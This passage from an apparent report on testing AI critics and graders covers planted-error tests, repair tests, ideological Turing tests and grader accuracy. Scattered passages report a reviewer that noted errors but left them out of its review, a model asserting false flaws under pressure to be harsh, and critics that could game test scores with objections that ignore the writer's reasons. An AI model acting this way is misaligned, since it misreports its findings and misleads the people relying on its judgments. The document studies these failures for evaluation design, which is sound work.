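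Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tried to find the most important part of each paper. A model extracted the paper's findings, the conclusions behind them and the results behind those conclusions, then ranked the findings by their relevance to the paper's goal. It then changed the paper so that the top finding was no longer properly supported. For example, it turned a correlation into a cause, or cut a reported score from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych made 391 faulty versions of 133 papers and, as a control, 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling.

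They then compared reviews of the original and altered papers. If a reviewing system noticed the damage, its reviews should have become more negative and included more discussion of whether the research was sound. For every system they tested, any difference between the effects of the damage and of the harmless edits was small enough to be due to chance. The measures worked, because they clearly detected an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score.

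Those systems ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and later ones do better. On 115 of the same broken papers, *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned the planted error in 27% of cases, and three other systems did so in 15% to 21%. In some of its misses, ProReviewer had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. A two-reason test would rightly count these as failures, because the councillor never sees the notes.

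Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant across three levels, in 30 new papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. But the models could report any number of problems, so these results don't show which problem a model would report if it had to pick one. A system that finds both flaws in the Mill Street text could still tell the councillor only about the silent buses.

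Some critics might even target weak points by design. *Argument Undermining* (2021) describes a model that writes counter-arguments by finding and attacking weak premises. Its examples came from online discussions, where the "weak" premises were the sentences other people had quoted to attack. People quote what they can easily answer, so a critic trained on their choices could learn to do the same.

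### The repair test

The two-reason test checks which reason a critic attacks, but not whether the objection reveals a deep problem or a slip that the writer could quickly fix. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Bob objects to Alice's utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the most good overall, because it has trouble with infinite amounts of good. This is a sensible objection if Alice hasn't considered such cases, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if she says that her theory covers only finite amounts.

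In the repair test, somebody fixes a position's known flaw, and graders score the same critique against both the original and the repaired version, using centrality times strength. The *survival rate* is the share of the critique's force that remains:

score against the repaired version / score against the original

One version of the Mill Street text uses a figure from the other town. The repair replaces that figure with the result of a two-week trial on Mill Street, in which buses ran a quarter faster. Before the repair, Critic A argued that the time saved is too short to be worth the parking, and Critic B argued that a figure from a town without traffic lights proves nothing about Mill Street.

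| Critique | Original | Repaired | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the time saved is not worth the parking | 0.50 | 0.45 | 90% |
| B: the other town has no traffic lights | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |

The scores are invented. B keeps a little force because it also doubted that buses could gain so much on such a short street.

B wrote the better critique of the text it received. It found a serious flaw in the evidence, which is useful to a council that wants to know whether the proposal's reasoning holds up. B's low survival rate is a fault only if the critic's task was to answer the steelman, and in that case the tester should have said so in the prompt. Otherwise the tester would be faulting B for failing to address evidence it never received.

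The survival rate should always appear with the two scores behind it. A weak critique that scores 0.04 both times has a survival rate of 100%, but a tiny change in a grader's opinion could halve that rate. For a whole set of critiques, dividing the total of the repaired scores by the total of the original scores is safer. For A and B together, that gives 0.60 / 1.10, or about 55%.

The version of the proposal that adds new traffic lights and advance tickets would be a poor choice for this test because it recommends a larger project, and a critique could lose force simply because the subject had changed. The tester should keep the claim word for word and alter only the flawed passage. If the town is invented, the tester can invent the trial too, but a repair to a real proposal has to use evidence that exists. Somebody also has to check the edits. Annotators checked a sample of Dycke and Gurevych's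 altered papers and found that about 90% of the edits did damage the reasoning, but only 79% changed no more than necessary.

Repairs usually make a text longer, and graders may score a critique lower just because the position now looks more thorough. The tester can measure this effect with a sham repair that adds the same number of words about something irrelevant, such as the history of Mill Street. If B's score falls from 0.60 to 0.54 after the sham repair, then 0.06 of its loss after the real repair is not due to the trial. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used this kind of control. It compared deleting statements of limitations from 21 papers with deleting equally long background passages, and found almost no difference in how models ranked the papers.

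Scoring one fixed critique against both the original and the repaired text removes the noise that comes from asking the critic for a new critique of the repaired text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) revised papers and had models review them again. Two annotators then looked at objections that the models had made to the original papers but not to the revised ones. Of the 174 that rewriting could have answered, the revisions had dealt with only 81, and the other 93 had disappeared without being addressed. Dycke and Gurevych found that even after harmless edits, the overlap between the points in the old and new reviews ranged from 27% to 57%, depending on the system.

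Whether the critic produces a new critique is still worth reporting as a separate result. If critic B reads about the trial on Mill Street and repeats its complaint about the other town, it has not taken the text into account.

### Famous arguments, leading prompts and training on the score

Models can repeat the standard objections to famous arguments without reading the text closely. In experiments by Kierans and colleagues, some models recovered the conclusions of classic moral arguments just as well without the source passage as with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without it. Models recognise less famous texts too. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers from a recent conference, it recognised 28, and it was right all 27 times that it named the first author. It did not claim to recognise any of 20 invented titles.

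New or invented positions are therefore the safest material. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they tested. A tester who wants to use a famous argument can change it so that the standard objection no longer applies. For example, a critic that brings up infinite amounts of good against a utilitarian who has explicitly excluded them is repeating a memorized objection.

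The wording of the prompt can change what the test measures. "Criticise this proposal" tests what a critic does by default, while "Give the strongest objection to the main reason" tests what it can do when told where to look. Both are worth knowing, but a councillor will probably type something like the first. Wording can also affect some models much more than others. In the astrophysics papers, long, detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 12% to 37% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

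Pressure to be harsh can lead a critic to assert flaws in a sound argument. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument ten times and never asserted a flaw. When it also had a note saved from a student's request for strict grading, it asserted a flaw every time. It called one move a straw man after praising the same move without the note. A tester who demands the strongest objection should include positions without a serious flaw and allow the critic to say that it found none.

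Results also go out of date. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 raised doubts about novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. If what a critic attacks can change that much between versions, a score of 70% on the two-reason test applies only to the version tested.

The tests will be least reliable for critics trained to do well on them. A critic could learn that test positions always have two reasons and that the longer one is usually the main one. To prevent this, the tester can vary the number and length of the reasons and keep some kinds of position out of training. The survival rate is harder to protect. The objection that shops on Mill Street would lose customers who drive scores 0.4 against both the original proposal and the version with the trial, so it survives completely. It would also survive any other repair to the writer's reasons, because it doesn't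 mention them. Training on survival alone would reward a critic for collecting objections like this and ignoring what the writer said. The tester could detect such a critic by its high share of blank entries for the attributed claim.

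## Asking people who hold the view whether it was stated fairly

In all of these tests, graders decide for themselves what a position claims, but the people who hold it may know better. If two graders disagree about whether a critic has paraphrased the Mill Street proposal fairly, for example, its writer could quickly tell them.

### Rapoport's rules and Caplan's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wants critics to satisfy the people they criticise, and credits the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The blog post *Use Rapoport’s Rules for better conversations and disagreements* quotes Dennett's version, which in short is:

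1. Restate the position so well that the person who holds it says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially if many people would dispute them.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the other person.
4. Only then start to criticise.

Dennett offers the rules as a remedy for caricaturing opponents. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he warns that critics who look for hidden contradictions tend to read arguments uncharitably. Those readings are easy to attack but usually have little to do with the real issue.

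With AI critics, the rule about agreement would also help the judge. The critic that wrote about noise would have to tell the councillor that it doesn't dispute the gain in speed. The rule about learning something would probably just produce flattery.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that people in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule about restating an opponent's view, and that it may often not be worth following. But he finds such restatements very valuable for forming a quick first impression of a debate. A councillor with a long proposal and a critique of it is in much the same situation.

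The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2011), turned the idea into a test. Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, replied that this could be measured. In the original Turing test, a computer passes if a judge who converses with it and with a human can't reliably tell which is which. To pass Caplan's *ideological Turing test*, a person has to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents".

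Caplan proposed to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan added that the test should compare people in the same field, because an economist can't be faulted much for failing to explain a political philosophy.

One commenter pointed out that the voters have to hold the view themselves, since a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. Another complained that Caplan had cut the words "In my experience with these things" from the start of Krugman's remark, which made it bolder than Krugman intended. Annotators have to look for dropped qualifications like this one, along with other distortions.

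The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an attempt from the same week. A libertarian wrote liberal arguments, and more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded. The writer blamed this partly on readers being on guard because they knew a libertarian had written the text. A tester can prevent that by hiding who wrote what. The writer also thought the text lacked the aggressive rhetoric readers were used to from liberals. This is harder to fix, because it suggests that readers judge an argument's tone along with its content.

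### An experiment with 1,800 people

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a written version of this test on three topics that divided people in Britain: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, and each person wrote three reasons for their own view and three that somebody on the other side might give.

Brand and colleagues rewrote all the reasons in the first person and removed the insults. Where one writer had called opponents "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic, the raters read only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me."

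Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not know which side had written each reason. Every reason received ten ratings from each side.

Brand and colleagues used ratings from the side being imitated to decide whether an imitation passed. Under their *absolute* criterion, an imitation passed with a rater who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7 on the scale). Under their *relative* criterion, it passed if its rating was at least as high as the average rating that side gave its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

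| Who wrote the imitation | Whom they imitated | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of the vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of the vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

(The two figures for supporters of the vaccines ought to be equal. Opponents gave their own side's reasons an average of 5.57, which rounds to 6, so the two criteria are the same there. One of the figures is probably a slip.)

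The vegans' relative score is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for passing was low. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of only 4.49, which rounds down to 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"), so a vegan's imitation passed whenever a non-vegan had no opinion about it. An average 0.01 higher would have raised the threshold to 5. Non-vegans rated the reasons for veganism slightly higher, at 4.55, than the reasons against it. Many people who eat meat have presumably never needed a reason, and a person can agree with a reason without holding the view it supports.

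Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of a topic was better at passing the relative criterion, after allowing for differences between writers, raters and reasons. They had predicted that people who read a lot about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, would do better, but found no sign of this. On veganism, such people did worse under the absolute criterion, possibly because vegans discuss veganism more than other people do and had the harder task under that criterion.

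People who passed thought better of their opponents. On veganism, an estimated 70% of those who passed the absolute criterion disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%, so most of the gap under the absolute criterion may come from the non-vegans, who passed that criterion far more often. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant. The writers on vaccines did not answer these questions.

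Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. To tell which, one would have to know how often genuine reasons pass at the same threshold, since many of those will also fail if the threshold is near the average.

### Equal treatment of two sides

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted Caplan's test as a goal. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should be capable of "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". The evaluation that Anthropic published with this goal measures something different.

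The evaluation consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay on each party's health policy. Another model then grades the answers.

In the technical notes to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader compares two answers and rates A as better, B as better, or the two as similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. When the task is to argue for something, the grader considers each answer's evidence and persuasiveness.

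*Opposing perspectives* measures how much an answer hedges. An answer scores 1 if it argues confidently for one side, and 5 if it has so many reservations that a reader can hardly find a position. Answers that probably deserve a 4 or 5 count as acknowledging the other side, so a high percentage could come from fair-minded answers or from evasive ones. Anthropic also counts refusals.

In November 2025 the even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models leave little room for improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results without the company's usual standing instructions. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from fairer handling of requests for funny stories with a political point and requests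 to persuade the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

The graders were fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, and two Claude models agreed 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise managed 85%. But most pairs are even-handed, so two graders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.55. If *p* is the agreement expected by chance, then

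(0.92 − p) / (1 − p) = 0.55

which makes *p* about 0.82. The two models therefore covered a little over half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. These percentages compare models with models and people with people, so they can't tell us how often a model would agree with a person.

Some of the disagreements were about substance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer merely noted that the issue is complex and people see it differently, or in which the arguments were clearly unequal in depth. Claude marked both kinds down.

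Even a perfect grader could not use this method to tell whether a model had made the best case for either side. Suppose a model writes one essay in favour of the Mill Street bus lane and another in favour of keeping the parking. The first argues only that the street would be slightly quieter, and the second argues only that parked cars shield pedestrians from puddles. If the essays are equally clear and persuasive, the method would rate the pair as even-handed, though supporters on both sides would object strongly to how their views were presented. Two equally distorted essays would also pass.

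The measure can also penalise good work, because a model that makes the best case for each side will write two unequal essays if one side has much better evidence. Anthropic designed the evaluation to catch a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, and it is useful for that.

### Showing a critic's restatement to supporters

Brand and colleagues' method doesn't need a model as the judge, and a tester could adapt it to AI critics. The tester would first copy out the claims that the critique attributes to the position, which graders already record on the score sheet. These claims may differ between the critique's opening summary and its objections, so the tester should copy out both versions.

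Next, for comparison, the tester asks supporters of the bus lane who have not read the critique to explain the case for the lane in their own words, at about the same length. The tester removes any insults from the statements, puts them all into the first person, shuffles them, and shows them to other supporters.

Raters may recognise a model's prose style. To check for this, the tester can ask them at the end to guess which statements came from an outsider and explain their guesses. If they guess well but can't name anything wrong with the content, a low acceptance rate may only mean that they dislike the style.

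Brand and colleagues asked raters whether they agreed with each reason. To evaluate AI critics, it is better to ask people who hold the view, "Would you accept this as a fair statement of the case?" A supporter may agree that a proposed change would make a street quieter but still object to a summary that gives quiet as the main reason. Raters who reject a statement should say what is wrong or missing.

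Whether the raters should read the proposal first depends on which version of the argument the critic had to answer. If it was the best reading of the text, the writer is the best rater, and other supporters need the text in front of them. Without it, they might accept a restatement that says "cyclists would be safer", which many of them believe but the proposal doesn't mention. If the critic had to answer the best available case, supporters should judge the restatement against everything they know.

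Suppose the supporters accept 80% of the genuine statements and 60% of the critic's restatements. The tester should publish both figures, because the gap of 20 percentage points is easier to interpret than a pass mark and avoids the trouble with rounding. It also helps to include a few deliberate distortions, such as the car ban. If many raters accept those, they are not reading carefully, and a small gap is not evidence that the critic's restatements are fair.

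A critic can restate a position perfectly and still attack a minor point. It could summarise the Mill Street proposal to the writer's satisfaction, then spend the whole critique on the noise of buses. That would still be a weak man, because a good summary doesn't change which claims the critic attacks. An evaluation therefore has to report how central those claims are to the argument, as well as whether people who hold the view accept the summary. Training a critic only on acceptance would probably produce summaries that people accept, followed by the same objections as before.

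### When supporters are poor judges

People may accept a restatement because it flatters them. The writer of the Mill Street proposal might gladly accept the claim that buses would run a quarter faster "at almost no cost to anyone", although the proposal does not discuss costs. Dennett's first rule makes this more likely, because under it a restatement should earn the person's gratitude as well as be accurate. Graders can catch some of these cases by marking each claim in an accepted restatement as stated, implied or absent in the original.

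People may also prefer a familiar version to a better one. Brand and colleagues say it helps to know the reasons a group gives most often, because a random sample of its members is more likely to agree with those reasons. They deliberately asked what an opponent would say rather than what the best reason was, because they wanted to measure awareness of the variety of reasons people have. Their results therefore do not show whether the vegans could have stated the best case for eating meat.

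An ordinary sample of non-vegans might not recognise that case either. If the critic had to answer the best available argument, the tester needs supporters who know the literature. Even they may support the same policy for different reasons. Someone who supports bus lanes because of the climate may reject an accurate summary of an argument about speed, so the raters' explanations matter as much as their votes.

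For many technical claims, such as the claim that the fourth step of a proof is valid, there is no group of supporters to ask. If a person wrote the claim, they can judge the restatement, preferably before they read the objections and become defensive. If a model wrote it, the tester could ask the model. But Reber and colleagues found that models were bad at predicting which points their own forecasts depended on, so a model's approval would be weak evidence that a critic had found what mattered. Comparing the restatement with the original text is more reliable here, and technical writing is often precise enough to make that fairly easy.

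## Using a model to grade critiques

Every test so far needs people to read critiques, which limits its size. Running the two-reason test on five critics with 200 positions, each in both orders, produces 2,000 critiques. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about eight weeks of full-time work to score them once. A model could score them in an afternoon, but it can misread an argument just as a critic can.

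### How a model graded the Aunt Dahlia objection

A strong model misgraded LMCA's mistaken critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, the one objecting that the premise about her belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline already contains an "ought". Two of the three experts gave it an overall score of 0 and the third gave it 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

The objection fails because people can report a belief without sharing it. Someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can still agree that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one. Similarly, an opponent of the Mill Street bus lane can report that most residents think the city ought to build it. The better critique found the hidden "ought" in the other premise, that all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Someone who denies all moral obligations could not accept that premise, because it would make her belief about Bertie true as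 well.

Opus 4's written reasoning included the fact it needed, that the premise "describes a belief". It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", called this a well-known fallacy, and praised the critique as insightful. It overlooked that a person can accept the premise and reject the "ought". It scored the critique's correctness at 1, while the experts' scores were between 0 and 0.2.

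The model may have misgraded the critique because it resembles the right answer. Attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" often hide an "ought" in a premise, and the good critique in the dataset opens with the same sentence as the bad one, then names the other premise. A grader that only checks for the usual objection would pass both.

Cooper and colleagues list this among Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, but consider it a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures. Opus 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models may well get this case right. Still, the critic had misread what a premise claims, and a grader that misses such misreadings will fail to catch some straw men.

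### Two measures of a grader

To find out how often a grader goes wrong, Cooper and colleagues use the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It takes two critiques of the same position and checks whether the grader prefers the one that the expert preferred. If the expert gave them overall scores of *a* and *b*, with *a* the higher, the loss is

- 0 if the grader also prefers the critique with score *a*
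- (*a* − *b*) / 2 if the grader scores them equally
- *a* − *b* if the grader prefers the critique with score *b*

A grader's error is its average loss for each position, averaged across positions. Swapping two critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 adds a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert might have swapped them on another day. In the Mill Street example, suppose an expert gives the critiques about speed, noise and the car ban 0.4, 0.2 and 0.045. A grader that ranks noise above speed but gets the other two pairs right has an error of 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07.

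On LMCA, random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an error of 0.080, a little under half as much. A few small models did no better than random ratings.

The other common measure is correlation. The research group Epoch AI reports a model's LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise together in a straight line. The estimated ceiling of 85 out of 100 is therefore a correlation of about 0.85.

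Both measures miss some serious faults. A grader that moved every score halfway towards 1, turning a 0.4 into a 0.7, would do just as well on both, but its published averages would make critics look far better than they are. Both measures also use only the overall score, so a good result doesn't show that the grader can tell which claim a critique attacks.

Mean squared error would penalize the inflated scores, but it also rewards graders for avoiding extreme scores. Suppose all the experts' scores are 0 or 1, and a grader picks the right one 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it makes the same guesses but answers 0.17 or 0.83, the error falls to 0.16, though it is no better at judging critiques. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models did better than simply giving every critique the dataset's average score, a bit over 0.3.

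### Progress since 2025

In 2025 the best model was clearly worse than a second expert. Cooper and colleagues compared several raters' scores with Emery Cooper's first ratings, using the same weighted sum of score differences they used to measure agreement among experts. A lower sum means closer agreement.

| Second expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
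| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Extra thinking before the answer made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

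In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues introduced the *Conceptual Reasoning Index*. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1 out of 100. The estimated ceiling for the index is about 91.

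Two fifths of the 73.6 comes from the other benchmarks, so it isn't a grading score and shouldn't be compared with LMCA's own ceiling of 85. The best models were still well below that ceiling. Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and if that trend has held, the best graders at the end of 2026 are somewhat better than Opus 5. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. They add new models to the index's website as companies release them.

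A model's general reputation is an imperfect guide to how well it grades. Claude Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index, even though Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5 refused.

### Training a grader on expert ratings

Expert ratings can also be used to improve a grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9, then calculated the grade as the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model puts 50% on 6 and 50% on 8, for example, the grade is 7. The same critique always gets the same grade, and the model doesn't have to write out any reasoning. This method was only slightly less accurate than letting the model reason at length, with a ranking error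 of 0.108 compared with 0.100.

They then trained the model on LMCA, with a target shaped like a bell curve around the expert's rating, so that predictions close to the rating were penalized less than distant ones. Without the curve, a model could learn to predict a middling rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest. The team repeated the training with five different splits of the data into training and test critiques, and the trained model beat the original on the test critiques in all five. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

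Most of the gain was in grading bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. After training, it gave none of them that high a score. This is a large improvement, but zero out of 58 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% for model-written critiques. The result also doesn't show how far the scores fell, and a worthless critique that gets 0.7 is still a problem.

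The gap between 29% and 10% suggests that the untrained model favored the way models write, perhaps because it sounds fluent and confident. But many of the model-written critiques are in LMCA because automatic graders disagreed about them or rated them highly, so the worthless ones were partly selected for fooling graders. The selection was fairly weak and did not target this model, so it may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester shouldn't expect an ordinary critic's worthless critiques to fool a grader 29% of the time.

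The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to see whether it had only learned to penalize a certain style. It kept its advantage, and rewording hardly changed its grades. Rewording had hardly changed the untrained model's grades either, so exact wording was probably never the main problem. A habit that survives rewording, such as conceding one point before making a sweeping objection, could still mislead both models.

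The results were less clear for critiques translated into Mandarin. In two of the five divisions, the model did worse on them after training than before. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they trained for four times as long on another division. The error there fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055 on the Mandarin critiques, and from 0.111 to 0.053 on the English ones. But shorter training had already helped with Mandarin on that division, so it remains unclear whether longer training would help on the two where the model got worse.

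The shorter training on that division used only 343 rated critiques. An expert spending ten minutes on each could rate that many in about 57 hours, so the method is realistic for a company that wants a grader for its own kind of position.

### Giving the grader something to compare with

A tester who doesn't want to train a model can put expert ratings in the prompt instead. Cooper and colleagues suggest this for grading new critiques of LMCA positions. If a position already has three rated critiques, the grader receives the rubric and all three critiques with their scores, then rates a fourth written by another model. They describe the results as "fairly accurate" but give no figure.

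The method makes sense because much of the difficulty in grading is understanding the position. A grader given the good Aunt Dahlia critique and its score of 1 would at least have information about where the experts located the "ought". Collecting three ratings for each of 100 positions takes about 50 hours, and the tester can then grade any number of new critics without collecting more. But the examples need to include both good and bad critiques, and many positions in the 2025 version of LMCA had only one critique or only bad ones. The examples may also help least with objections unlike any of them, which are the objections people most want from a capable critic.

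Instead of rated examples, the grader can use a list of the points that people made. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, developed a version of this for models that compare two answers to a question and write a critique explaining which is better. One part of their system learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique should cover. Another part labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the critique misstates it. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, then

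precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

F1 combines precision and recall. A misstated point counts as two errors and a missing point as one, so if two points are matched, two are missing and one is misstated, F1 is 4 / (4 + 2 + 2) = 0.5.

Li and colleagues used this score as an extra reward in training. With the reward, 17% of one model's correct choices came with an unreliable critique, compared with about 26% without it. They counted a critique as unreliable if its core arguments agreed too little with those in the human critique, so the training was bound to help somewhat on that measure. The stronger evidence is that their models also did better on seven benchmarks for picking the better answer.

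The formula has two defects as a test of whether critics engage with an argument. First, it gives every point equal weight. Suppose people made five points against the Mill Street proposal, one about speed and four about lesser matters. The critique about speed matches one and misses four, so it scores 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. A critique that covers the four lesser points and ignores speed scores 8 / (8 + 1) = 0.89. Second, the formula counts only points on the list, so a critic could add the whole passage about the car ban without lowering the score. A tester could fix both defects by weighting each point by how central it is and checking separately whether the critique attacks claims that aren't part of the position.

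A deeper difficulty is that good critics often say different things. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) used automatic measures of text similarity to compare models' critiques of 1,227 photographs with three human critiques of each. Just asking for shorter critiques raised one model's score for shared wording from 0.10 to 0.16, above the 0.15 that the human critics scored against each other. Removing the photograph lowered a measure of shared topics by only 0.03 on average, from around 0.6, so a critic that hasn't seen the picture can evidently resemble the human critics about as well as one that has.

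Matching points is better than matching words, so these results don't refute Li and colleagues' method. But Ghiasvand and colleagues also found that people were more selective than models, mentioning composition in 48% of their critiques, while every model did so in more than 97%. A score based on coverage would reward the models for mentioning it more often, although a photographer might prefer to hear about the one thing that is wrong.

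The study also tested model graders, and their ratings of small models' critiques differed sharply. In 100 pairs, each with one critique by a small model and one by a person, GPT-4o rated the small model's critique more useful 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 9% of the time. Both graders rated the strongest models' critiques above the human ones more often than not. They also largely agreed on how similar two critiques were in substance, so their disagreement was about what makes a critique good. Taste in photographs is presumably harder to pin down than the quality of an argument, but a tester who used only one of these graders would not have discovered the disagreement.

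### Models as raters of arguments and speeches

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open models on arguments that aren't critiques. The models compared arguments on the same topic in pairs. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ such that the probability of *i* beating *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). The best ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from human choices.

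The best model agreed with the human choice on 53% of individual pairs, compared with 36% for random guessing among "A", "B" and "tie". The study also reports a kappa of 0.493 for this model, but it lists 0.286 for random guessing, which should be about zero, so the percentages are safer to use. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from careless judgments. The models changed their answers between runs in fewer than 8% of cases, but a grader can repeat the same mistake every time, so its answers still need to be checked against human judgments.

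Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested something closer to centrality. Four models read debates and ranked the arguments by how well they held up, given which arguments attacked or supported which others. On short debates, the average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included examples with the reasoning spelled out. Correlations were lower on longer debates, and generally also when the arguments were shuffled without changing the relations between them. With the plain prompt, the models also ranked short arguments better than longer ones.

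These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and newer ones are probably much better. The correct ranking also came from a formula that gives every argument the same starting weight, so a model that marked down an argument for being silly would lose points. But a grader of critiques has to work out how a position's reasons depend on each other, so these results are a reason to test graders on long positions as well as short ones.

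The largest of the three studies, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), had 23 models rate 631 complete opening speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by old computer systems. One model gave speeches by human debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but rated those by GPT-2, a model from 2019, almost two points lower than people did.

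Sternlicht and colleagues then took the best grader from each of five model families and had them rate new speeches by GPT-4.1. All five rated these above speeches by expert human debaters. GPT-4.1 may have written better speeches, but no people rated them. The graders had done well on human speeches and clumsy machine ones, but fluent machine speeches were a new kind of text. A grader checked on last year's critics may likewise be unreliable on this year's.

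### Checking a grader before relying on it

The most important step is to have experts rate a random sample of the critiques the tester wants to grade, from the same critics and on the same kind of position. Two experts could each rate 100 critiques in about 17 hours. The tester can then measure the grader's error against one expert's ratings and compare it with the other expert's error against the same ratings, as in the comparison with GPT-5. Without the second expert, the tester can't tell whether a loss of 0.2 is poor or about as good as people manage. Comparing the grader's average score with the experts' is also useful, because neither ranking error nor correlation detects inflated scores.

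A grader may agree with experts overall and still miss straw men, so the tester should plant some. The tester can take a fair critique of the Mill Street proposal and change the claim it attacks, so that it says a bus lane "will not put an end to delays" or objects to a ban on cars. The grader should mark the new claim as absent from the proposal. The test should also include unaltered critiques, because otherwise a grader that flags every critique would pass.

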